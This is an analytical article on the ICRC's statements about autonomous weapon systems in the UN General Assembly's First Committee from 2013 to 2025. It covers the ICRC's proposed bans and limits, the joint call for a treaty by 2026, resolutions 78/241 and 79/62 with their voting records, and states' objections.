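# ICRC statements on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee

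## The First Committee, the ICRC and its position before 2023

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva that works to protect and assist people caught in armed conflict. Each October one of its officials addresses the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, where all UN member states discuss disarmament and international security. In 2013 the ICRC began using these speeches to address autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force without human intervention after someone activates them. At first it mostly asked states questions. From 2021 it asked them to adopt new binding law, and in October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

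### How the committee works

The First Committee's agenda runs from nuclear weapons to small arms, and a session lasts about five weeks. The 2022 session ran from 3 October to 4 November, according to *United Nations General Assembly First Committee* (2022) by IANSA, which campaigns on small arms. The work has three phases, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) gives their dates for 2025. Delegations held a general debate from 8 to 17 October, in which a speaker may raise anything on the agenda. Thematic discussions followed until 28 October, each on one subject, such as nuclear or conventional weapons. The committee acted on draft resolutions from 30 October to 6 November.

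One or more states submit each draft resolution, and the UN gives it a number beginning with "L.", for limited distribution. Austria and its co-sponsors submitted the first draft on autonomous weapons in 2023, as L.56. The committee adopted it on 1 November, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. That vote only recommended the text to the full Assembly, which adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241. Every member state belongs to both bodies, so the same governments vote twice on the same text, though the numbers can differ.

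A resolution of this kind is not legally binding, because the Assembly can make recommendations to states on disarmament but cannot make law for them. Accordingly, in its 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, the committee "underlines", "stresses" and "calls upon", and it "decides" only to put the subject on the next year's agenda. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol, and it binds the states that join it.

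The Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty or adopt one by majority vote, which is why the choice of forum matters. In July 2012 a UN conference working by consensus failed to agree on an Arms Trade Treaty. The ICRC regretted this in *Weapons* (2012), its speech to the committee that October. The Assembly adopted the treaty by vote the following April.

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons outside the First Committee, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose five protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Its parties, which decide by consensus, took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on them in 2016. According to the ICRC (2021), in 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed to work towards "consensus recommendations" on "aspects of the normative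 and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty or something much weaker.

Any single state can block a decision in the CCW, whereas a General Assembly resolution can pass despite a handful of votes against it. The CCW's consensus rule has some merit, since a treaty that the main military powers have accepted will constrain more weapons than one they have voted against and then ignored. However, the rule also allows a state that wants no treaty to take part in the talks and prevent one.

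### The ICRC's part in it

The ICRC is a UN observer, so it can speak in the First Committee but cannot vote. Its standing comes from its role in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought and protects those not taking part. The ICRC's *Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate* (2021) describes a mandate to spread knowledge of that law and "to prepare any development thereof". Asking for a new treaty is therefore within the ICRC's mandate, though only states can agree to one.

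The ICRC presents its views to the committee in speeches of a few pages, such as its *Statement to the First Committee* (2025), and in longer working papers with footnotes, such as one from the same year (ICRC, 2025). A speech can be shorter than its published text. In 2019, for example, Robert Mardini, the ICRC's Permanent Observer to the UN, delivered an abridged statement and the ICRC published the full text.

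### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a set of technical indicators that stand in for the intended type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The ICRC (2026) now uses the wording "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", which means much the same.

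In practice, a weapon is autonomous if no person picks the specific thing or person it hits. An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous, because an operator watching a screen picks the target and fires. A landmine arguably is, and some specialists describe mines as crude autonomous weapons. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a simple sensor and trigger are enough. Several autonomous weapons were already in service by 2021, including air defences on warships, systems that protect tanks against incoming munitions, and loitering weapons (which circle until they find a target) for use against radars.

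### From questions to limits, 2013 to 2020

The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, but its 2012 speech raised cyber warfare and did not mention autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Déclaration du CICR aux Nations Unies sur les armes, 2013* (2013), the French text of a speech of 16 October 2013, mentions them. *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the speaker as Kathleen Lawand, a senior legal adviser.

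Lawand told the committee that truly autonomous weapons did not yet exist but that research was advancing quickly. She doubted whether they could ever tell civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, or take the precautions the law requires. She also asked whether public conscience would let machines hold "a power of life and death on the battlefield" (in translation), even if they could obey the law, and who would answer for a war crime: the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander. She asked states to consider these issues well before anyone developed the weapons, but she did not ask for a rule.

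In its 2013 speech, the ICRC had described a machine with artificial intelligence that hunts for individuals. The following October, *Weapons* (2014) instead defined the subject by autonomy in the "critical functions" of searching for, identifying, selecting and attacking targets. By that definition, some weapons already in use had considerable autonomy, so the problem was now a present one. The ICRC now doubted that such systems could comply with IHL "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", but it asked only that the CCW's parties continue discussing the subject in 2015. The First Committee itself was doing little more at the time. Stop Killer Robots (2014) expected it to adopt its yearly resolution on the CCW without a vote.

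The ICRC made a substantive request in *Weapons* (2015), which encouraged states to turn to "fixing limits on autonomy in the critical functions of weapon systems". It also told the GGE's first meeting in Geneva that states must now work to establish limits (*Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). In New York, *Weapons* (2018) suggested writing these limits as a positive obligation of human control, and asked states what type and degree of control the law and ethics require. In *Military needs can never justify using inhumane or indiscriminate weapons* (2019), the ICRC conceded that existing law already restricts these weapons, since the people who plan and carry out attacks must obey it whatever weapon they use, but added that this law "does not provide all the answers".

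In October 2020 the ICRC still had not settled what legal form the limits should take. Véronique Christory, its senior arms control adviser in New York, told the committee that states must agree on limits "with some urgency". In her statement, *Disarmament efforts essential to address humanitarian concerns of weapons technologies* (2020), she said these could be binding rules, policy standards or best practices. By May 2021 the ICRC was asking for new law.

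### The position of May 2021

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules, with three parts:

1. A ban on unpredictable systems: those whose design or manner of use means that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. A ban on systems that people design or use to apply force against persons.
3. Limits on every other autonomous weapon. These would cover the types of target (for example, only objects that are military by nature), the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use (for example, only where no civilians are present). They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

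Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented the position in a speech to diplomats, and a background paper gives the reasons for it. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the British disarmament group Article 36 described the position as a significant development for its conclusion that new law was necessary and for the structure it proposed.

The humanitarian reason for banning unpredictable systems is that nobody can protect civilians from unforeseeable strikes, which may also escalate a conflict. The legal reason is that customary IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, those that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it or limit its effects in this way, and the lawyer who reviews it beforehand faces the same problem. Machine learning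 makes this worse, because its workings are hard to explain even in a calm setting and some systems could change their own targeting criteria during use. The ICRC offered no separate ethical argument for this ban. Its closest argument concerned accountability, since it is very hard to hold anyone responsible if no one can explain why a weapon struck a particular person.

The ICRC says this ban would largely clarify existing law. The word "sufficiently" is a problem because the position sets no threshold for how well a user must understand a weapon, so two states could agree to the same wording and approve very different weapons.

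The humanitarian case against targeting people is more ambitious. It concerns civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded or captured). The law protects both groups, but whether a person qualifies depends on conduct and intent. Soldiers surrender and react to wounds in many different ways, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting and regain it afterwards. The ICRC saw no way to standardise these signs and changes in a target profile, and the facts may also change between launch and strike. Maurer, speaking for the ICRC, asked how a weapon would spare injured soldiers with no one there to recognise their condition.

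The ethical reason concerns agency, responsibility and dignity. The ICRC argued that only people are moral agents, and that a decision to kill made without human deliberation fails to recognise the humanity of the person killed. Such a decision also removes human restraint, since a soldier may choose not to shoot even when the law would allow it.

The ICRC's legal argument, which is a judgement about likelihood, is narrower than its ethical one. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but it did not say that they are always unlawful. The example of a desert with only enemy soldiers in it partly answers the legal argument. It does not answer the ethical one, which would apply even if every person killed were a lawful target. The case for a total ban therefore rests more on ethics than on existing law.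 The ICRC could cite the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent, and could add that, as far as it knew in 2021, no one was using other autonomous weapons against people.

For all remaining systems, the ICRC based its limits on existing military practice. The humanitarian concern is greatest in towns, where a civilian bus might match a profile meant for military vehicles, or bystanders might be near a genuine target. The legal concern is that a commander's judgement can become outdated. A lorry that soldiers are using at launch may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon finds it, so the ICRC wanted to restrict targets to objects such as missiles and military radars, whose status hardly changes. Limits on duration, area and the number of strikes also help keep the original judgement valid. The ethical concern applies to anyone whose life the machine process endangers,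 even by accident. Supervision is meant to give a person enough time and information to think.

Advocates of autonomous weapons point to their speed, to swarms that need few operators, and to weapons that keep working when an enemy jams communications. Some also claim better precision, or better compliance with the law than human soldiers achieve. The ICRC rejected the comparison with soldiers because humans use both kinds of weapon. It said the comparison should be between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not. That seems right, but the ICRC also asserted that autonomy weakens precision, by which it meant the user's knowledge of what the weapon will hit. An advocate could accept that users would know less and still maintain that fewer bystanders would die. The background paper has no casualty data that would settle this.

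### Two weapons under the three rules

The first example is a warship's missile defence. The crew switches it to automatic, and it fires when its radar detects an object whose speed and course fit the profile of an incoming missile. No one chose that missile as a target, so the system is an autonomous weapon. Neither ban applies, because it aims at projectiles and its effects are fairly easy to predict as long as the profile is narrow and stable, but the limits still apply. If the ship is on the high seas, away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, and the automatic mode is on only for short periods with an operator able to shut it off, the system is much like the existing practice that the ICRC took as its model. Close to a busy port or under a civilian flight path, the same equipment would need tighter restrictions or would have to stay off. If an upgrade replaced the fixed profile with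 software that kept learning at sea, the ban on unpredictable systems could apply.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover a small drone that searches an area for human beings by body heat and outline and attacks anyone who matches. The accuracy of the sensor, the size of the area and the degree of human supervision would make no difference. If the drone recognises people through opaque machine learning, the proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would probably cover it too.

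The drone would fall outside the rules if it only found people and an operator then had to decide on each strike, because it would no longer be autonomous in the ICRC's sense. The ICRC described similar "sentry guns" at some borders and military bases, which select human targets on their own but need a user to authorise the shot. A software upgrade, or just a change of military doctrine, would be enough to turn them into forbidden weapons, which suggests that any treaty along these lines would be hard to verify from outside.

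Crewed tanks and warships are harder to classify because they are objects with people inside. In its October 2021 speech, the ICRC referred to force "against persons as opposed to objects", which would put an attack on a crewed tank under the limits rather than the ban. In its background paper, the ICRC acknowledges that the ethical concerns extend to any system that endangers human beings, and leaves the exact scope of the prohibitions for discussion with states.

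### The committee in 2021 and 2022

The ICRC presented its new position to the First Committee on 11 October 2021, calling for the two bans and for strict regulation of all other autonomous weapons. It added that the rules would still allow other military uses of AI, including software that helps people decide whom or what to attack. It also told states that the CCW's review conference, two months away, was "a decisive moment", but the conference passed without negotiations on a treaty.

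A year later, the ICRC was also asking for concrete moves towards treaty negotiations. It had called for them in *Autonomous weapons* (2022), after the GGE's last session of the year in July, and Laurent Gisel, who headed the ICRC's legal unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, repeated the call to the committee on 12 October. In his speech, *In these times of heightened international tension, shared humanitarian values must be* (2022), he warned of weapons "unpredictable by design" and welcomed the growing number of states that considered it both necessary and feasible to combine prohibitions with restrictions.

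Nine days later, during the thematic debate on conventional weapons, Austria read out the 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia, China, India or Israel. The 70 states saw an "urgent need" for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", and wanted people to remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. They referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" but did not call for a treaty, a position close to the ICRC's in 2020.

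They were also more cautious on substance. They noted convergence in the CCW on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and regulating the others. Like the ICRC's proposal, this approach has two tiers, but its prohibitions cover much less. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful, and the text does not single out weapons that target people.

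Article 36, in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), attributed the omissions to drafting for broad appeal and thought the list of signatories mattered more than the wording. States that wanted a treaty had signed alongside NATO members that had so far avoided supporting one. Stop Killer Robots, in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), called the joint action a building block towards a treaty. Both groups were campaigning for that treaty and had good reason to read the statement generously, but the range of signatories is a matter of record. Article 36 no longer expected a meaningful formal outcome from the CCW and wanted states to use 2023 to choose between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate.

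## 2023 and 2024: the 2026 deadline and the first two resolutions

The ICRC had been asking for a treaty since May 2021 but had not proposed a deadline. On 5 October 2023, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on states to conclude negotiations by 2026. Four weeks later, the First Committee voted on its first draft resolution on autonomous weapons, which contained neither a deadline nor a request for a treaty.

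### The joint call

In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, Guterres and Spoljaric asked world leaders to "launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument" and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". Guterres had already proposed that deadline in his New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper from earlier in 2023, according to *UN addresses AI and the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an article by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

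Guterres and Spoljaric argued that autonomous weapons may make governments readier to fight, because they seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians, and may escalate a conflict by accident. Robotics and AI were also becoming easier to obtain, and reports of testing and use were increasing. They argued that a decade of UN discussions had provided a basis for explicit rules.

The call follows the ICRC's 2021 position in substance (two bans, and limits on everything else), but its wording is looser in two places. It describes the autonomous targeting of people as "a moral line that we must not cross", then asks for a ban on machines that can take lives "without human involvement". A government could reply that whoever launches the weapon is involved, which would exempt most of what the ICRC wants to ban. The call also describes machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable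 software which writes itself". That is an overstatement, since developers can freeze a trained model and test it before use. A more defensible worry is that a frozen model may still behave unexpectedly in surroundings unlike its training data.

Laurent Gisel, who had also spoken for the ICRC in 2022, was more careful when he addressed the committee on 11 October. In *The international community must restore the vision of disarmament* (2023), he asked for a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans", wording that rules out the argument about involvement. He repeated the ICRC's earlier concern about machine-learning software that is opaque and changes during use. He cited the joint call but did not mention 2026, and encouraged states to take "bold and principled political action to move to negotiations".

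The GGE had made some progress, which Gisel also had to address. In May 2023 it had set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and restrictions. The ICRC responded that this could form the basis of new rules, but that states would need more specific and practical ones. Gisel told the committee that states must "go beyond merely recalling existing legal frameworks". Japan later praised the GGE's consensus that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, a rule that only restates existing law.

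### Resolution 78/241

Austria tabled the committee's draft, L.56, and the ICRC (2024) counted 43 co-sponsors. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), fits on two pages.

In the resolution's opening paragraphs, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It recognised that new technologies could in some circumstances help protect civilians. It also expressed concerns, including about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It welcomed the GGE's work, noted a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, and acknowledged several international conferences. It recognised the contributions of the ICRC and others, and the Secretary-General's "efforts" within the New Agenda for Peace, but did not mention that these efforts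 included a call for a treaty by 2026.

In the four operative paragraphs, which contain the actual decisions, the Assembly:

1. stressed the "urgent need" to address the challenges, "in particular through" the GGE, and to keep improving its understanding of them;
2. asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and submit a substantive report the following year;
3. asked him to invite views from the ICRC, regional organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, and to print them in an annex;
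4. put the subject on the next session's agenda.

The Assembly did not call for negotiations, define the weapons or propose any rule for them, which helps explain the wide support. The committee approved the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The number of votes in favour fell mostly because ten fewer states took part in December.

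Several states that voted for the resolution did not want a treaty, or at least not yet. According to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the United States supported the draft but said "the time is not right" to negotiate a binding instrument. Australia took the same view. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report, citing the report's cost and noting that the CCW's parties had already made their views known.

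Between the two votes, the CCW's parties met in Geneva and gave the GGE a new mandate to work out elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. UN members took the same approach in September 2024 in the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. According to UNRIC, they agreed to continue talks on an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty and states that wanted a list of good practices could both accept the GGE's mandate, so it postponed their disagreement.

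### The Secretary-General's report and the ICRC's 2024 speech

In August 2024, Guterres published the report that the Assembly had requested, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88). Most of it summarises states' submissions, and it ends with his own conclusions. He had received 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

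Guterres concluded that there was "widespread recognition" of the need for human control and a "strong sense that time is running out" for preventive action. He again called for a treaty by 2026, as Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reported. He also called the General Assembly "a venue for inclusive discussions". Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, used that phrase to argue that states should leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. For the nearer term, Guterres proposed only that the GGE complete its mandate as soon as possible and that the Assembly hold informal consultations.

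The ICRC contributed its views to the report, and Gisel endorsed both proposals in his 17 October address to the committee, the ICRC's *Let us remember that disarmament saves lives* (2024). This time he named the deadline twice, repeating the joint call for a treaty by 2026 and later promising to support "every effort to build political momentum" towards that date. He restated the two bans and the limits, and urged states to develop the rolling text, the GGE Chair's working draft, into the basis of a binding instrument.

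Gisel also told the committee that the submissions showed "broad support for the development of new international law". That may well be right, but the submissions are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because governments that want a treaty had more reason to write in, and a reply from a bloc such as the European Union does not show how strongly each member feels. The Assembly was more cautious about the same replies in its next resolution. It found a "broadly shared view" that the world must address the problem urgently, but did not mention new law in that finding.

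### Resolution 79/62

Austria introduced the second draft, L.77, on behalf of its co-sponsors. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has twelve operative paragraphs and a longer preamble, which mentions a treaty for the first time. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument under a two-tier approach of bans and restrictions. Noting these calls commits no one to act on them, and the Assembly left out both the 2026 deadline and the ICRC's part in the call. It also reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and stressed the role of humans in the use of force.

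The Assembly began the operative paragraphs by noting the report "with appreciation" and welcoming the high number of submissions. In the next three paragraphs it backed the GGE by encouraging states outside the CCW to join or to attend as observers, calling on the GGE to fulfil its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025", and inviting the CCW's parties to take the report into account. It then called for a comprehensive approach covering legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security questions.

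Five paragraphs set up two days of consultations in New York in 2025, with all UN members, the ICRC and civil society taking part. Delegates could raise subjects that the GGE had not discussed in detail. The Assembly invited the GGE's Chair to brief the delegates, wanted the meeting to follow a GGE session if possible, and asked the Secretary-General to provide support. The last paragraph put the subject on the following year's agenda.

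Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described the consultations as a way to advance "slow-moving negotiations". Strictly speaking, there were no negotiations, and the Assembly had asked the meeting only to consider the report and improve understanding. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to vigorous opposition from a few states, "notably the United States". Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* attributes the two-day limit on the talks to a concerted push by states that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. Both groups were on the losing side of that bargaining, but their account fits the resolution's text and the 2023 position of the United States, which helped to weaken the resolution and then voted for it.

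The committee approved L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. The General Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
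| Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 13, including India |
| Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |

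Yes votes in the Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024 entirely because of better attendance. Seventeen states that had missed the 2023 vote voted yes in 2024. Among states that voted both times, four moved to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) and seven moved from yes to abstention. Those seven were Nicaragua and six states near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine).

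Poland's remarks in 2023 suggest a reason for its changing its position. It supported the first resolution because the text tied the subject to the GGE, and said that other forums often lack the expertise and do not balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity. The second resolution created a forum of the kind Poland had criticised, though a small one.

Some individual paragraphs also had less support. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists 135 committee votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, for the paragraph mentioning the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. The paragraph on two days of talks in New York passed by 131 to 4, with 20 abstentions. Fewer delegations take part in such votes, so the totals are not directly comparable with the 161 votes for the whole text, but abstentions were clearly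 higher. The three paragraphs that backed the GGE passed without separate votes.

### The objections, and how the ICRC answered them

A state's vote is a poor guide to its view of a treaty. China abstained in 2023, although it supports negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". Pakistan and the United States both voted yes, but Pakistan wants a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, while the United States opposed starting negotiations. The explanations of vote are more informative, but Belarus, Mali, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates gave none on the draft in 2023, according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

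Russia has gone furthest in arguing that existing law is enough. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate said that IHL applies fully to these weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". On this view, states should concentrate on obeying existing rules. Türkiye, which abstained in 2023, also thought existing law would be sufficient. According to the joint call, IHL does apply, but without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

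The debate supports the ICRC on this point. Türkiye said that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control conflict with IHL, whereas Russia said that autonomous weapons could perform better than human operators and did not make such control a condition. The United States and Australia also wanted to clarify how IHL applies, and had proposed draft articles to do so in March 2023 with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but they thought this work should be finished before anyone negotiated a treaty. Different readings of the law are a reason to clarify it, but states could do that in a non-binding text. The ICRC therefore needs a further argument for binding rules, and its argument is largely ethical in the case of its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

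Russia rejects the ethical argument. Its delegates said in both years that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot by themselves justify banning a type of weapon. India's objection was narrower and procedural. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), from the country's Permanent Mission to the UN, says India voted against the paragraph on applicable law because human rights law and international criminal law fall outside the committee's subject. Gisel's 2023 speech repeated the ICRC's legal argument for the ban alongside the ethical one. The legal argument is a reply to Russia that does not rely on ethics, but better technology could weaken it.

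Russia also complained that the resolutions dwelt on the dangers of autonomous weapons. It said that these weapons can reduce human error and help to fight terrorism and clear mines. The Assembly had acknowledged in both texts that new technology might protect civilians. The ICRC's answer in the joint call was that governments may start more conflicts because of these weapons, even if they seem to lower the risk in each attack, but neither side gave the committee figures.

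The most common objection was to the forum. Russia, India, China, Israel and Türkiye all argued in 2023 that the subject belongs in the CCW, where military and technical experts take part, and that talks in the Assembly would duplicate or undermine that work. India repeated in 2024 that parallel processes waste effort and resources. Russia added that countries outside the CCW can already attend the GGE. Brazil, which had chaired the GGE and voted yes, agreed that its meetings are open in practice but thought they might benefit from "fresher views".

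Gisel replied in 2024 that the Assembly, with nearly universal membership and a wider remit, could "support and accelerate" the GGE's work, and that states should use "every available avenue". He had the stronger argument on duplication, because the Assembly had tied two days of talks closely to the GGE's schedule. Russia's suspicion that the sponsors wanted a second track is harder to dismiss. The ICRC had not asked states to abandon the CCW, but Human Rights Watch had. Stop Killer Robots wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", in which Russia would lose its veto.

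Definitions were another obstacle. Iran said in 2023 that the draft did not clearly define its subject. China objected that the text left out the word "lethal" in places and so confused two concepts, and Türkiye wanted agreement on a working definition before anything else. The joint call uses the ICRC's definition, which covers weapons that destroy objects, such as an unmanned radar, as well as weapons that kill people. China would presumably find that too broad. States could settle the scope during negotiations, but if a body that works by consensus has to settle it first, any one state can delay the rest.

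The ICRC's deadline had critics even among the resolution's supporters. South Korea voted for the resolution in 2023 but warned that "an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful", and in 2024 Russia opposed "artificial deadlines". In October 2024, Gisel responded that use of the weapons was increasing and that states had to regulate them "before they become ubiquitous". This is a good reason to hurry, but it does not show that 2026 was achievable. The first New York consultations were due in 2025 and no state yet had a mandate to negotiate, so the ICRC's timetable left at most two years for the whole treaty.

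## 2025: a call to negotiate and remarks on military AI

The consultations that the Assembly set up in resolution 79/62 took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025), at least 96 states took part, along with UN agencies, researchers and campaigners. They discussed law, humanitarian harm, security, technology and ethics in separate sessions, partly to draw in governments that do not attend the GGE. Reaching Critical Will reported that most of the states strongly supported a legally binding instrument.

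That probably means most of those that spoke. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists speakers from about 40 states, though a few spoke for groups. The United States, China, India and Israel are each listed once, in the session where the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed delegates on its work. None of the four is listed under humanitarian, security, technological or ethical questions. Russia later complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The complaint is partly fair, but several major military powers contributed to the problem by saying so little.

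ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric spoke at the opening. In *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she said the rolling text was "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations" and warned that states had little time left to regulate autonomous weapons before their use became widespread. She also raised their use by police and their spread to armed groups. Police use is a good reason to involve the Assembly, since the CCW deals with armed conflict. Spoljaric asked states to consider how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", which allowed for a free-standing process like the one that produced the landmine treaty.

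It is less clear whether she repeated the 2026 deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *UN General Assembly informal consultations in New York explores widespread concerns* reports that both she and Guterres did so in recorded opening statements. The ICRC's published text mentions the joint call but leaves out the year.

In September, 42 states told the GGE they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text and called on the group to begin, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). By October the text covered a working description of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and restrictions, accountability, and measures to reduce risk. The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) adds that states still disagreed about the scope of the prohibitions and about whether the measures should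 be legal or political. These are the ICRC's two main concerns. The 42 states were therefore proposing to settle the main disputes during negotiations instead of beforehand, but the GGE works by consensus, so they could not impose this on the others.

### The ICRC's speech and working paper

Laurent Gisel again spoke for the ICRC in the First Committee, on 17 October. In the published text, *UN General Assembly 80th session*, he called on states to act on their existing commitments, especially on explosive weapons in cities and on arms transfers, to make progress on nuclear disarmament, to stop leaving disarmament treaties, and to limit the human cost of new technologies. He included one sentence on autonomous weapons under the last point. The ICRC's working paper for the same session, *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025), has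 a section on them.

| | Speech | Working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "move quickly to negotiate a legally binding instrument" | Launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
| Deadline | None | Conclude by 2026 |
| Content of the rules | Not mentioned | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, with strict limits on all others |
| Forum | Build on the GGE's work | All available channels, including the CCW and the General Assembly |
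| Evidence of support | "a large and growing number of States" | The 42 states, the submissions to the Secretary-General and the May consultations |

Gisel had named the deadline twice in his speech a year earlier. The ICRC did not explain why it left the deadline out of the 2025 speech, but the paper shows that it had not dropped the date. The simplest explanation is that the speech was short and had a lot to cover, and the paper could include the detail. The ICRC may also have seen little use in reading out a deadline that states were unlikely to meet, although several delegates still cited it at an event in New York on 23 October, according to UNODA. The speech made clear that the ICRC wanted a treaty soon, but not what the treaty should prohibit.

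The published speech also has two sentences that are missing from the copy the ICRC filed with the UN, one on the growing destruction caused by innovation in warfare and another on the ICRC's recommendations about military AI. Delegates may not have heard either of them, because the filed copy still has a bracketed note, "launched yesterday", beside the title of a report, which suggests that Gisel or a colleague prepared it for reading aloud. The request on autonomous weapons is almost identical in both texts.

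Gisel's third point bears on autonomous weapons too, because the landmine treaty is a precedent for banning a weapon that its victims set off. One state had left the convention on cluster munitions, and six had announced that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty or suspend it. Finland, one of the six, told the committee that it needed mines because of its long border with Russia, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). In its paper the ICRC replied that IHL exists precisely for times of armed conflict, and it credited the treaty with a fall of more than 75 per cent in mine casualties from their late-1990s peak. That is good evidence that a ban can save lives, but it does not address Finland's argument that its own security had got worse. Governments with the same worry may hesitate to give up autonomous weapons.

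### The separate line on military AI

The ICRC treats other military uses of AI separately from autonomous weapons. Among these, its main concern is AI decision-support systems, software that informs military decisions that people still make. Such a system might pick out possible targets in drone footage and leave an officer to decide whether to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

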